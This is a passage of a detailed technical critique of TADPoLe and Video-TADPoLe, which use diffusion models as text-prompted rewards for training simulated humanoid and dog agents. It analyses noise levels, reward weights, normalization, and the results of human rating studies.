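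Video-TADPoLe applies the same formulas to windows of n consecutive frames, using AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. AnimateDiff denoises all the frames in a window together, but each frame has its own noise sample and its own pair of terms. A frame can be first in one window, last in another, and at any position in between. Its reward is the average over these n positions:

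r = (1/n) Σᵢ [symlog(2000 · r_align,i) + symlog(200 · r_rec,i)],

where i is the frame's position in the window.

With n = 4, the reward for an action depends on up to three earlier frames and three later ones, so the program can compute it only after the later frames have been rendered. Each window needs only one pair of predictions, because the program can reuse the results for all four frames. With n = 1, the formula reduces to TADPoLe's, although the score still comes from the video model.

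### Why a matching prompt might change the prediction more

Maximizing the alignment term makes sense only if the prompt changes the prediction more for frames that match it. Luo and colleagues argue that it does. Without a prompt, the network only has to turn the noisy latent into some clean image, which it does with small changes towards the nearest plausible one. With a prompt, if the latent contains features that fit the description, the network does "extra work" to bring the image closer to the description, so the two predictions differ a lot. If nothing in the latent fits the prompt, Luo and colleagues expect the predictions to differ less.

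The last step is the doubtful one, since a prompt that contradicts the picture can also change the prediction a great deal.

### Two possible images

The earlier example, with two equally likely pictures (+1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch), shows what values TADPoLe's terms would take with an ideal network and a single noise sample. If α = σ = 1/√2, as before, and the noise sample is zero, the noisy picture is 0.71 for the match and −0.71 for the mismatch.

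The network's estimate of the clean picture is +1 with the prompt. Without it, the estimate is tanh(αx̃/σ²), or 0.76 for the match and −0.76 for the mismatch. If x̂ is the estimate of the clean picture, the noise prediction is (x̃ − αx̂)/σ. This gives:

| | Matching picture (+1) | Mismatched picture (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction with the prompt | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Noise prediction without the prompt | 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 | −1 + 0.76 = −0.24 |
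| Alignment term | (0 − 0.24)² = 0.06 | (−2 + 0.24)² = 3.10 |
| Reconstruction term | 0.24² − 0² = +0.06 | 0.24² − 2² = −3.94 |

The alignment term is about 55 times as large for the mismatched picture, so it ranks the two pictures in the wrong order. The reconstruction term ranks them correctly. Changing the noise level would not correct the alignment term's ranking, because at every level the unconditional estimate is closer to +1 for the matching picture than for the mismatched one, so the prompt can change it less.

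TADPoLe adds the two terms, so the reconstruction term might still correct the order, depending on how large the values are. With the values in the table, it does, giving a complete reward of 7.26 for the match and 2.06 for the mismatch. Symlog compresses both of the mismatch's large scaled values so strongly that the reconstruction term can cancel most of the alignment term despite its smaller weight. But these rewards are far above the range of 0 to 1 that Luo and colleagues report. If all the terms were 10,000 times smaller, the rewards would fall within that range and the order would be wrong, with 0.012 for the match and 0.41 for the mismatch.

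A trained network could still produce the right order if it responded only weakly to a contradictory prompt. Suppose the prompt moves the network's estimate only part of the way to +1. The full distance is 0.24 for the match and 1.76 for the mismatch, so the fraction covered would have to be at least 7.4 times as large for the match. That is a demanding condition, but the training loss doesn't rule it out. The network trains on pictures with their own captions, so the loss does little to constrain its response to a caption that contradicts the picture.

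### What trained networks do

Luo and colleagues tested the reward on one image with two prompts, and on one prompt with two images. In both tests, the matched pair scored clearly higher at middle noise levels, while the scores were similar at very low and very high levels. They measured the complete reward, not the alignment term alone, but for rewards between 0 and 1 the reconstruction term could decide the order only if it were several times as large as the alignment term. The alignment term therefore probably behaved as they expected. However, two comparisons are very few, and only one was between images, which is the kind of comparison a reward is needed for.

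Kong and colleagues provide more evidence for Luo and colleagues' argument, although only about choosing captions. Besides the test of relations described earlier, their squared distance did better than the raw denoising error at matching attributes to objects (72.0% against 62.9%). It also did better at picking the true caption from five word orders (40.1% against 23.5% on one set of photographs and 49.3% against 33.2% on another).

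Accuracy varied greatly between relations. It was 78.9% for "sitting on" and 84.1% for "wearing", but only 14.3% for "covered in", where guessing would give 50%. With "covered in", the false caption usually changed the prediction more than the true one. Since 14.3% is one in seven, this result may rest on very few photographs.

Luo and colleagues' pictures also show that a prompt can strongly affect a frame that does not match it. They added noise at level 500 to frames of a simulated dog that had fallen over, then used Stable Diffusion to remove it with the prompt "a dog walking". The model often replaced the fallen dog with one standing or walking. When the dog was already walking, the model reproduced the frames fairly accurately. They say a reward can use this difference, and one that favours accurate reconstruction could. But if the prompt is what makes the dog stand up, the alignment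 term could be higher for the fallen dog. The demonstration doesn't settle this, because Luo and colleagues removed the noise over many steps, while the reward uses one prediction, and they did not show the result without a prompt.

Agents trained with this reward learned to stand and kneel, so the score must often favour the right frames. This is an empirical fact about trained networks such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the theory of ideal networks doesn't explain it. The same formula may not work with another diffusion model, especially one that follows prompts more strictly.

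### How the weights affect training

Luo and colleagues tested five pairs of weights on two humanoid tasks for which the simulator has its own reward formula. They used TADPoLe to train agents to stand and Video-TADPoLe to train them to walk. The table shows the return under the simulator's formula, which was not used to train these agents. For comparison, agents trained directly on the formula averaged 288 for standing and 275 for walking.

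| Alignment weight | Reconstruction weight | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2000 | 249.8 | 2.7 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 240.1 | 121.2 |
| 2000 | 200 | 262.2 | 226.3 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 195.9 | 152.3 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 218.2 | 90.2 |

Swapping the two weights reduced the walking return from 226 to 2.7 but hardly affected standing. Luo and colleagues conclude that the alignment term is crucial. The table supports this for walking, but it doesn't show what either term does alone, because neither weight is ever zero.

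The two terms also overlap. As shown earlier, the reconstruction term equals the alignment term plus a cross term, 2a·b, where a is the error that remains with the prompt and b is the change the prompt makes. If we ignore symlog's compression, the complete reward with weights w₁ and w₂ is

(w₁ + w₂)‖b‖² + 2w₂ a·b.

With weights of 2000 and 200, this is 2200‖b‖² + 400 a·b. Swapping the weights gives 2200‖b‖² + 4000 a·b, which leaves the weight on the squared distance unchanged and makes the weight on the cross term ten times as large. The swapped weights may therefore have failed on walking because of the cross term, which depends on the noise sample, rather than because the squared distance counted for too little.

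In the two-image example, the cross term puts the images in the right order. Without symlog, the full reward is higher for the matching image only if the reconstruction weight is more than 0.76 times the alignment weight. The three pairs of weights that meet this condition had the three lowest walking returns, and the best pair has a ratio of only 0.1. On walking, then, the trained network behaved very differently from the ideal one. The results for standing show no clear pattern.

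The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In their main walking experiment, Luo and colleagues ran the best weights with five random seeds (separate training runs that differ only in their random numbers) and got an average return of 145.6, with a standard deviation of 48.2. The 226.3 appears again in their comparison of normalizations, as an average over three seeds. Those three runs can't be part of the five, because the five would then have a standard deviation of at least 98. A setting chosen because it scored best in a few variable runs tends to score lower in new ones. The average of 145.6 is close to the 152.3 and 121.2 that two other pairs of weights reached. The table is therefore good evidence against the swapped weights, but much weaker evidence that 2000 and 200 are better than the rest.

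### How normalization affects training

Luo and colleagues also replaced symlog with four alternatives, keeping the weights at 2000 and 200. Direct scaling leaves the weighted terms as they are. Symexp, the inverse of symlog, enlarges high values exponentially. Min–max rescaling uses an estimated minimum and range to fit the reward between −1 and 1. Standardization subtracts an estimated mean and divides by an estimated standard deviation. The table gives returns computed with the simulator's formulas and averaged over three seeds.

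| Task | Symlog | Direct scaling | Symexp | Min–max | Standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 267.2 | 239.7 | 241.5 | 256.8 | 236.6 |
| Humanoid walking | 226.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 61.3 | 134.7 |
| Dog walking | 81.2 | 35.3 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 5.1 |

Symlog scored highest on all three tasks. The differences were small for standing, but the walking humanoid scored 226 with symlog and only 4.6 with direct scaling. Luo and colleagues suggest that symlog brings the rewards of different diffusion models and environments to about the same scale. This could matter because both walking tasks use AnimateDiff, while standing uses Stable Diffusion 2.1.

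Scale probably isn't the whole explanation, since min–max rescaling and standardization also adjust the scale and did badly on the dog. Symlog also changes which behaviour earns the highest return. Suppose the scaled alignment term alternates between 10 and 0 for one policy and stays at 3 for another. The alternating policy earns more under direct scaling, averaging 5 against 3, but the steady policy earns more after symlog, averaging 1.39 against 1.20. Symlog therefore reduces the incentive to reach a few very high-scoring frames at the expense of the rest, which may help an agent that has to keep walking.

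Min–max rescaling and standardization only multiply the reward by a positive number and add a constant, if the estimates they use stay fixed and apply to the whole reward. Every humanoid episode has the same length, so neither operation then changes which policy has the highest return. Yet the walking return was 4.6 with direct scaling, 61.3 with min–max rescaling and 134.7 with standardization. TD-MPC's sensitivity to the size of the rewards might explain these differences, as might chance, since there were only three seeds. The comparison also favours symlog, because Luo and colleagues selected the weights with symlog in place and did not tune them again for the alternatives.

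### How zero-shot the method is

Luo and colleagues call TADPoLe zero-shot because the policy learns from a prompt, without demonstrations or the simulator's own reward. The humanoid and dog policies do train this way, but the team chose the method's weights by comparing returns on humanoid standing and walking under the simulator's reward formulas. They also tried windows of one, two, four and eight frames for walking and reported the best for each task. The walking results therefore used settings partly fitted to the same task.

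The zero-shot claim is stronger for kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. The simulator has no reward formula for these poses, so nobody could have tuned the weights on them, and Luo and colleagues used the same weights throughout. But the poses share the humanoid body and the scenery with the tasks used for tuning. Luo and colleagues had given the scenery green grass and a blue sky, which probably makes the frames look more like photographs. Someone with a new robot and no reward formula would have to hope that the weights of 2000 and 200 still work, or judge the trained policies by eye. The Meta-World experiments depart further from zero-shot training because they add the simulator's sparse success signal to the reward.

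### One noise sample per frame

TADPoLe uses one noise sample per frame, whereas a diffusion classifier may average hundreds for one picture. The two predictions for a frame share that sample, but each frame gets a new sample and a new noise level, so the same pose can score differently at two consecutive steps.

The reconstruction term probably varies more than the alignment term because of its cross term, and *MMG* warns that an estimate of such a difference between two errors can be negative when the true value is positive. Kong and colleagues plotted the squared distance and the error reduction against the noise level, averaging 50 samples at each level, and the squared distance gave the smoother curve. The large weight on the alignment term may have helped partly for this reason.

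Much of the remaining variation averages out over an episode. If the reward at each step varies independently with standard deviation s, the return over 300 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 7s. If one pose scores higher than another by d at every step, its return is higher by about 95d on average. The difference between two such returns has a standard deviation of about 10s, so for a single pair of episodes, the average difference equals one standard deviation when d is about a tenth of s. Averaging therefore helps with a pose that the agent holds, but much less with an event that changes only a few frames.

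TD-MPC also averages over the noise when it learns to predict the reward. Its small model predicts the reward from the state and action, which contain no information about the noise sample, so the squared loss pushes the prediction towards the average reward over many noise samples. The planner uses this prediction. Neither kind of averaging corrects a score that favours the wrong frames on average.

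Luo and colleagues name the repeated sampling of noise as a limitation, warning that two long training runs with the same prompt can produce different behaviour. Their results don't show how much of this comes from the noise, because training runs also differ in their initial network weights and in the actions the agent tries. On the standing task, the standard deviation over five seeds was 8.8 for TADPoLe and 16.9 for VLM-RM, whose CLIP similarity involves no random noise.

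The published ablations do not vary the number of noise samples per frame. A direct test of its effect would train several policies with one, four and sixteen samples. Using four samples would raise the total from 4 million noise predictions to 16 million, and using 250, as Krojer and colleagues did for each picture and caption, would raise it to a billion. Using the same noise sample for every frame would make the scores of similar frames easier to compare without adding computation. However, Wang and Chen found that some samples hide important parts of a picture, and an agent could learn to exploit the quirks of a sample that never changed.

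## How the noise level changes what is measured

Noise hides small features of a frame before large ones, so the noise level determines which features can affect the reward. TADPoLe draws a new noise level for every frame, but for poses it uses only levels between 400 and 500.

### What survives the noise

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, write the variance of the noise that Stable Diffusion adds at step t as

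βₜ = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², where i = (t − 1)/999.

Each step keeps a fraction 1 − βₜ of the variance already there, so the clean frame's share after t steps is

αₜ² = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₜ).

For a latent of unit variance, this share is 0.90 at level 100, 0.35 at level 450 and 0.014 at level 900.

The share is the same in every cell of the latent. Large features remain detectable at higher noise levels because they cover more cells, and noise averages out over many cells. Suppose two poses differ by one standard deviation of the latent in each of n cells. A detector given the locations of those cells could add up their evidence, and the difference would then be √n · αₜ/σₜ times as large as the noise. The last three columns of the table give this ratio for a hand of 16 by 16 pixels, a body covering about a tenth of the frame, and the whole frame.

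| Noise level | Frame's share of the variance | Hand (4 cells) | Body (400 cells) | Whole frame (4,096 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 5.9 | 59 | 187 |
| 450 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 28 |
| 700 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 19 |
| 900 | 0.014 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 1000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

At level 700, a change in the hand is smaller than the noise, but a change in the whole body still stands out. As the noise increases, texture within a single cell disappears first. These ratios overstate what a real network can detect, because they assume that the location of the change is known in advance.

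Experiments on image generation, which runs from high noise to low, find the same order. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) changed one word of the prompt twice during generation, from the balls in "two balls on a street" to another object, such as mugs, and then to a material. The final picture had the layout of the balls, the shape of the mugs and the texture of the material. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 recovers broad shapes first and details last. *Diffusion in Diffusion* (2023) placed pictures of different sizes on a background of noise and found that the content of larger pictures settled earlier.

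The last column of the table also fits a defect that Lin and colleagues found. Even at level 1000, the average of each channel can be recovered from the noisy latent, and the network learns to reproduce it during training. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, so Stable Diffusion makes pictures of medium brightness even when prompted for a solid black background. A reward computed near level 1000 would probably respond to the frame's overall brightness and colour, and hardly at all to what the agent was doing.

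### Why very low and very high levels fail

Written with the network's estimates of the clean frame, x̂(y) with the prompt and x̂ without it, the alignment term is

r_align = (αₜ²/σₜ²) · ‖x̂(y) − x̂‖².

The first factor falls from 8.6 at level 100 to 0.53 at level 450 and 0.015 at level 900, while the second usually rises. At level 100, most of the frame is intact, so the network can restore it without using the prompt, and the two estimates are nearly the same. At level 900, the estimates may show different pictures, but the first factor shrinks the difference to almost nothing. In the earlier example with two possible pictures, an ideal network's average alignment term for the matching picture is 0.05 at level 100, 0.34 at level 450 and 0.01 at level 900.

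Luo and colleagues warn that a low noise level could reverse the ranking of frames. When a frame already fits the prompt, both predictions reconstruct it, so a better fit can mean a lower reward. A frame that does not fit could score higher if the prompt changed the estimate of that frame even slightly, because the first factor multiplies that change and is 16 times as large at level 100 as at level 450.

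At high noise levels, they expect the network to fill in general structure whatever the prompt says, but other evidence suggests that the prompt matters a great deal there. *Diffusion in Diffusion* supplied a prompt for only 100 of 1,000 denoising steps, and the picture matched the prompt best when those steps came first, when there is most noise. *ELROND* (2026), which uses gradients to find the directions in which a model can vary a picture's content, reports that these gradients generally grow with the noise level and peak at the highest levels.

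Luo and colleagues' own pictures support this. When they added noise at level 700 to frames of the simulated dog and removed it with the prompt "a dog walking", Stable Diffusion soon produced invented pictures, though it preserved more of the original when the dog was walking. At high noise levels, then, the output seems to depend more on the prompt than on the frame. This is just as bad for a reward, because a kneeling figure and a standing one would get almost the same score.

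### How TADPoLe's range was chosen

Luo and colleagues chose noise levels from 400 to 500 based on the two comparisons described earlier, one between prompts and one between images, in which the reward clearly favoured the matched pair only at middle noise levels. They found that this range worked for both the humanoid and the dog, and used it unchanged for Meta-World.

The noise level that best separates the two images Luo and colleagues compared may not be the best for separating two similar poses. They report no policies trained at other levels, so their results show that the range works, but not how much worse 300 or 600 would be.

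Drawing the level at random also makes the reward vary. The factor αₜ²/σₜ² is 0.74 at level 400 and 0.38 at level 500, so the same difference between the two estimates of the clean frame counts about twice as much at level 400. The estimates probably differ more at level 500, which would offset part of this effect.

### Informative levels in other models

Li and colleagues also found a middle level, 500, to be the best single level for classifying pet breeds with the diffusion classifier. *Revelio* (2024) instead trained classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features, testing levels from 25 to 500. Low levels worked best for pet breeds and aircraft types, and middle levels for the broader categories of Caltech-101. Low-noise features therefore contain the details that distinguish breeds, but a score based on noise predictions may miss them because the prompt has little effect on the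 predictions at those levels.

Flow-matching models use a different noise scale, mixing image and noise as xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε, with t between 0 and 1. In the example from Jeong and colleagues described earlier, the useful levels for Stable Diffusion 3-m were between 0.73 and 0.93. If these are values of t in this formula, the image's share of the variance falls from 12% to 0.6% across that range, which corresponds to levels of about 650 to 980 in the older Stable Diffusion models. TADPoLe's range corresponds to t between 0.54 and 0.62, where Stable Diffusion 3-m might largely ignore the prompt.

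The conversion is only a rough guide. A latent with more cells or channels can withstand more noise, so the features that remain visible at a given share of variance differ between models. The example also shows only one picture, and the useful levels change with the task and the model. When Jeong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to classify some of 3-m's pictures, it was less sensitive to the noise level than 3-m and classified some correctly at every level. Anyone who replaced TADPoLe's diffusion model would therefore need to choose the range again.

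### Why video models need more noise

A text-to-video model can recover a frame partly from its neighbours. *AnimateDiff* (2023) introduced the video model that Video-TADPoLe uses. Its attention layers let the prediction for one frame use information from the others. Because each frame has its own noise sample, a feature that the noise hides in one frame may be visible in the next.

If a figure holds still for n frames, averaging the noisy frames leaves the figure unchanged and divides the noise variance by n, which multiplies αₜ²/σₜ² by n. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, two such frames at level 550 reveal about as much as one at level 450, and eight at level 700 about as much as one at level 400. A moving figure reveals less because its positions do not line up from frame to frame.

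Luo and colleagues suggest that this leakage is why Video-TADPoLe worked better with noise levels between 500 and 600. More noise makes it harder to copy structure from neighbouring frames, so the prediction depends more on the prompt and on the motion the model learned in training. As evidence, they show pictures in which AnimateDiff restores the dog's movements from noise level 700 more faithfully than Stable Diffusion, which denoises each frame separately. They do not report walking returns for different noise levels, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

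Some of the same researchers later used level 700 for robot manipulation, with video models adapted to a simulator (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*). They note that frames at this level can look like pure noise to a person. One adapted model still restored a recognizable button from such frames when given the prompt "a robot arm pushing a button", although its adaptation videos contained no button task. Because the prompt names a button, the restored image doesn't show how much of the button came from the frame.

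Step numbers are also hard to compare between models. The small video model that Luo, Zeng and colleagues trained on simulator footage has a linear noise schedule, in which βₜ rises by the same amount at each step, so a given step number corresponds to more noise than in Stable Diffusion.

### Policy discrimination

Training a policy at every candidate level would be expensive, so Luo, Zeng and colleagues chose levels from recorded videos. They call the procedure policy discrimination:

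1. Take one video of an expert performing a task and one of a poor attempt, with attempts of intermediate quality if available.
2. Compute Video-TADPoLe's reward for each video under the task's prompt, trying different noise levels, window lengths and strides (the number of frames between the starts of successive windows).
3. Keep a setting that gives the expert video the higher reward, and train policies with it.

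The manipulation experiments used windows of eight frames, a stride of four and a noise level of 700 with every model. For walking, the noise level depended on the model. The humanoid experiments used 500 for a model adapted on still images and 700 for one with retrained motion layers. The dog experiments used 600 and 700 for the same two models.

The procedure requires someone to know what success looks like and to have a recording of it. This added little work in this study, because the researchers had already collected demonstrations to adapt the models. It is a serious demand for TADPoLe's original purpose, because someone who has only the prompt "a person kneeling" has no expert video, and producing one may require the trained policy they are trying to get. Luo, Zeng and colleagues reduce the need for recordings by reusing settings for new prompts in the same environment, which they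 say worked without problems. A recording of walking could then provide the noise level for jumping, but not for a new robot in a new simulator.

A test on two videos is also easy to pass by luck. A setting that scored videos at random would rank the expert's first half the time, so about ten out of 20 such settings would pass. With four videos, a random setting would get the whole order right only once in 24 tries on average. The test would also be more demanding if the poor videos included near misses, such as a gripper that touches the handle but fails to pull. A reward must separate these from success, which is harder than telling an expert's arm from one that waves about far from the door.

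### A posture and a small detail in one prompt

The prompt "a person standing with hands on hips" describes both a posture and the position of the hands. Luo and colleagues trained one policy with this prompt and another with "a person standing with hands above head", both at noise levels 400 to 500, and the two figures held their hands in different positions. The first figure could stand after 1.5 million training steps and had its hands on its hips by 2 million. One range of noise levels was enough to teach both the posture and the hand position, at least as judged by eye.

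But moving the hands from the hips to above the head also moves both arms, which cover many more cells than the hands. A closed fist would be a harder test, because in the table above, a change confined to a hand is only 1.5 times as large as the noise at level 450, compared with 15 times for the body. Less noise would make the fist easier to detect, but it would also let the network restore the body's posture without the prompt.

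Luo and colleagues tested neither of two possible remedies. One is to score each frame at two noise levels, which would double the number of noise predictions. The two scores would need separate weights, and Jeong and colleagues' experiments with reweighting suggest that good weights depend on the task and are hard to find without labels. The other remedy is to split the prompt between noise levels. *Multiresolution Textual Inversion* (2022) learns text embeddings for different noise levels, on the reasoning that text should supply the basic class of an image at high noise and its details at low noise. A reward could use "a person standing" at a higher level and "a closed fist" at a lower one.

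## Poses and walking

A figure that holds a pose produces nearly the same frame at every step, so a reward that scores frames one at a time can specify the pose completely. It can't do this for walking, because a clip of a walking figure contains the same frames when played backwards and so gets the same total score, apart from random noise. Showing each frame twice would halve the figure's speed without changing the average score.

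A reward that scores each frame separately gives the agent a reason to freeze in its highest-scoring pose. Walking could match that return only if every frame of the stride scored as high as that pose. Luo and colleagues therefore used TADPoLe for poses, but for walking they used Video-TADPoLe, which scores several frames together.

### The simulated humanoid and dog

Both bodies come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a fixed set of benchmark tasks in the dm_control software (Doron, Trochim and colleagues, 2020). The humanoid has 21 joint angles in ManiSkill's port of it to another simulator (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*). The dog is an elaborate model based on a commissioned skeleton (DeepMind, 2020), and it has 73 joint angles in EnvPool, a software library that includes the suite's tasks. Luo and colleagues call both bodies challenging because they have many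 possible actions and complex dynamics, and because an episode doesn't end when the body falls.

Luo and colleagues repainted the scenery, shortened the episodes from 1,000 steps to 300, and started every episode from the same joint positions. The fixed start probably makes learning easier, but a policy that kneels from one starting position might fail from another. They say that robustness to the starting position was not their focus. They evaluated each policy after 2 million steps rather than choosing the best point in training.

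The policy receives more information than the reward uses. EnvPool lists torso velocity and foot forces among the dog's observations, and a policy can use these readings to control the body. The agent can therefore learn to move at a particular speed, but the reward gives it no incentive to do so unless the speed affects the rendered frames.

### Standing

Standing is the only one of the humanoid's poses in these experiments that the simulator can score. Luo and colleagues describe its formula as a function of how straight the spine is, but the code in ManiSkill's port multiplies four factors:

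reward = effort × head height × upright torso × stillness.

Each factor is at most 1. The head-height factor reaches 1 when the head is at least 1.4 metres above the ground, and the torso factor reaches 1 when the torso is close to vertical. The stillness factor falls as the body moves horizontally. The effort factor falls as the agent uses stronger actions, but never below 0.8. A perfect episode of 300 steps would return 300.

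Luo and colleagues trained each of the stronger methods with five random seeds. With the prompt "a person standing", TADPoLe's average return was 254.4 (standard deviation 8.8), and that of VLM-RM, the CLIP-similarity reward, was 247.1 (standard deviation 16.9). The 7-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 8.5, so the two methods are indistinguishable on this task. Agents trained directly on the simulator's reward formula averaged 287.7, and TADPoLe's return was 12% lower. Stronger actions alone could explain this gap, and a reward computed from frames can't measure action strength directly.

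Two other methods failed. LIV, which also compares images with text but uses a CLIP-type model fine-tuned on videos of robots, reached 11.3. Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward function as code, reached 10.5. It used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current language models, so its score is a poor guide to how well the approach would work today.

### Four poses judged by people

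For the other poses, 25 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, watched one video per method and prompt. The table shows the percentage who judged that each video matched its prompt well enough.

| Prompt | TADPoLe | VLM-RM | LIV | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 60 | 52 | 28 | 4 |
| "a person doing splits" | 84 | 64 | 88 | 0 |
| "a person kneeling" | 64 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
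| "a dog standing" | 84 | 16 | 0 | 40 |

Luo and colleagues count a policy as successful if more than half of the raters accepted it. TADPoLe met this standard on all four prompts, VLM-RM on two, LIV on one and Text2Reward on none. VLM-RM passed the lotus position with 13 of 25 votes and failed kneeling with 12, so one vote would have changed either result. It fell well short on the dog, with 4 votes to TADPoLe's 21.

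LIV scored highest on the splits, with 22 votes to TADPoLe's 21, but a one-vote difference is no evidence that it is better. Only one rater accepted LIV's kneeling figure, so a method can pass the splits test without being good at poses in general. The splits may be easier because the body rests on the ground and doesn't have to balance. LIV may also have been lucky in one training run.

The suite has a standing task for the dog, which EnvPool lists as DogStand, but Luo and colleagues report no return for it. A return would have shown whether the dog that 84% of raters accepted also meets the simulator's definition of standing.

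Raters also compared videos from TADPoLe and VLM-RM and chose the one that looked more natural. They preferred TADPoLe for all four poses:

| Prompt | Preferred TADPoLe (%) |
|---|---|
| "a dog standing" | 87.5 |
| "a person kneeling" | 70.8 |
| "a person in lotus position" | 62.5 |
| "a person doing splits" | 62.5 |

These percentages fit 24 answers rather than 25, so 62.5% is probably 15 people out of 24. If everyone chose at random, 15 or more would choose TADPoLe about 15% of the time. The preference is clearer for kneeling, where that chance is about 3%, and clearest for the dog.

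For the dog, however, naturalness is hard to separate from success. Only 16% of raters thought that VLM-RM's dog was standing, so many may have preferred TADPoLe's dog because it was doing what the prompt described. The lotus position and the splits offer a fairer comparison because both methods passed on those prompts, and the preference there is weak. Luo and colleagues did not compare the naturalness of TADPoLe's figures with that of LIV's figures or of the standing figures trained on the simulator's formula.

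### One video per policy

More raters would give a more precise measure of what people think of a video, but would not show how often the method produces similar ones. Luo and colleagues warn that the same prompt can lead to different behaviour in another training run. If TADPoLe learned to kneel in only half of its runs, a study with one video would still have an even chance of recording a success.

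The four prompts together provide better evidence than any one of them. If the method succeeded on each prompt in half of its runs, all four videos would pass only about 6% of the time. So TADPoLe probably succeeds more often than not on prompts like these, although Luo and colleagues chose the prompts and other poses may be harder. The evidence that it beats VLM-RM across poses is much weaker, because four successes against two could easily arise by chance. Showing raters the results of five training runs per prompt would have been more informative than adding raters.

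Using a single camera angle is another limitation. An arm that appears to rest on a knee may be some distance in front of it, and the gap would change neither the reward nor the judgment of a rater watching from the same angle. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work score several camera views at once.

### Changing only the hands

The two standing figures, one with "hands above head" and one with "hands on hips", are further evidence about pose. Luo and colleagues judged these results themselves, without a rating study or a count over several seeds.

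The body, the scenery and most of the words in the prompt were the same in both cases. If the reward depended only on whether the frame showed an upright person, the agent would have had no reason to raise its hands in one case and place them on its hips in the other. Chance could produce one of these arm positions, but it is less likely to produce both under the right prompts. Several runs with the prompt "a person standing" would show how often the hands end up in either position without being prompted.

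These results, along with those for the lotus position, the splits and kneeling, are good evidence that the reward can measure pose as well as appearance. The prompts all begin with "a person", and the same method, with the same weights and noise levels, produced clearly different postures from them.

### Scoring four frames together

Video-TADPoLe's reward for a frame is its average score across all the windows that contain it. With a window of four frames, frame 10 belongs to four windows. In this invented example, the humanoid walks well until it stumbles at frame 12.

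| Window | Place of frame 10 in the window | Score of frame 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames 7–10 | last | 0.60 |
| Frames 8–11 | third | 0.58 |
| Frames 9–12 | second | 0.42 |
| Frames 10–13 | first | 0.40 |

The reward is (0.60 + 0.58 + 0.42 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.50. The stumble lowers the scores in the last two windows because the video model uses the other frames in the window to predict frame 10. So the reward for the action before frame 10 depends partly on what happened two frames later. A frame-by-frame reward would give frame 10 the same score whether or not the stumble followed.

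Scoring a window of frames also removes the guarantee that freezing gives the highest reward. An agent that freezes in its best pose produces a still clip of four identical frames, and a video model that has learned how people walk may score a moving clip higher. Whether it does depends on the model, because the formula itself does not favour movement.

Each timestep in ManiSkill's port lasts 1/40 of a second. If Luo and colleagues' frames are equally far apart, a window of four frames spans only 0.075 seconds of a 7.5-second, 300-timestep episode. A person takes roughly half a second per walking step, so the window might show a leg swinging forward but not the legs alternating. The agent would have to learn the full gait from many overlapping windows.

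Speed would also be hard to judge. At 1 metre per second, the figure moves 7.5 centimetres during the window. With the port's camera and a frame 512 pixels wide, that is about ten pixels, or little more than one cell of the latent. At half that speed, it would be about five. The port's camera follows the torso, so the figure stays near the centre and only the passing ground shows how far it has moved. The limbs' motion is better evidence of speed, because a faster walk usually involves quicker or longer strides.

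### Walking results

For comparison, Luo and colleagues built ViCLIP-RM, which extends VLM-RM to video. ViCLIP is a contrastive model trained like CLIP to match true pairs and separate false ones, but it pairs text with videos instead of images. It turns eight frames into one embedding, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the prompt's.

The table gives the returns under the simulator's walking formulas. Where there is a standard deviation, the result is an average over five seeds.

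| Reward used in training | Humanoid, "a person walking" | Dog, "a dog walking" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's formula | 275.1 ± 9.2 | 280.1 ± 3.1 |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| ViCLIP-RM | 25.5 ± 40.5 | 14.7 ± 9.8 |
| Text2Reward | 3.4 | 63.2 |
| LIV | 0.7 | 16.9 |

On the humanoid, Video-TADPoLe's lead over ViCLIP-RM is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. ViCLIP-RM's standard deviation is larger than its average, which suggests that one run did much better than the rest. For example, four returns of 5 and one of 106 would give about the same average and standard deviation. Luo and colleagues write that the ViCLIP-RM humanoid learned to take steps, but moved sideways in a lopsided pose.

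The dog's result is harder to interpret. Video-TADPoLe reached about a fifth of the return of the agents trained on the formula, and Text2Reward did equally well without using pictures. Luo and colleagues argue that their dog did better than its return would imply, because it appeared to take steps rather than stand still. With ViCLIP-RM, the dog struck a pose and held it, so scoring several frames at once does not by itself prevent freezing.

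For the humanoid, 84% of raters preferred Video-TADPoLe's motion to ViCLIP-RM's, and for the dog, 76% did. ViCLIP-RM's humanoid stepped sideways and its dog didn't move, so these majorities show that Video-TADPoLe's motion looked better than two clear failures, not that it resembled ordinary walking.

### Why the returns stay low

Luo and colleagues call the comparison unfavourable to rewards based on pictures, because the simulator's formula uses speed and energy sensors that such rewards can't use. The formula might require a certain speed for walking and a higher one for running, and the agent can't find out what those thresholds are. This is a fair point, since ManiSkill's port sets target speeds of 1 for walking and 10 for running, and the words "a person walking" don't determine the first number. An agent could walk convincingly at half the target speed and lose much of the possible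 return.

Still, hidden sensors may not explain the whole gap. Apart from a constant bonus that ManiSkill adds, the port's walking reward is the product of terms for effort, head height, upright torso and speed. Effort can lower the product by at most a fifth, but the humanoid's return of 146 is about half of 275. Head height and torso angle are visible in the frames, so the humanoid could in principle have learned them from a picture-based reward.

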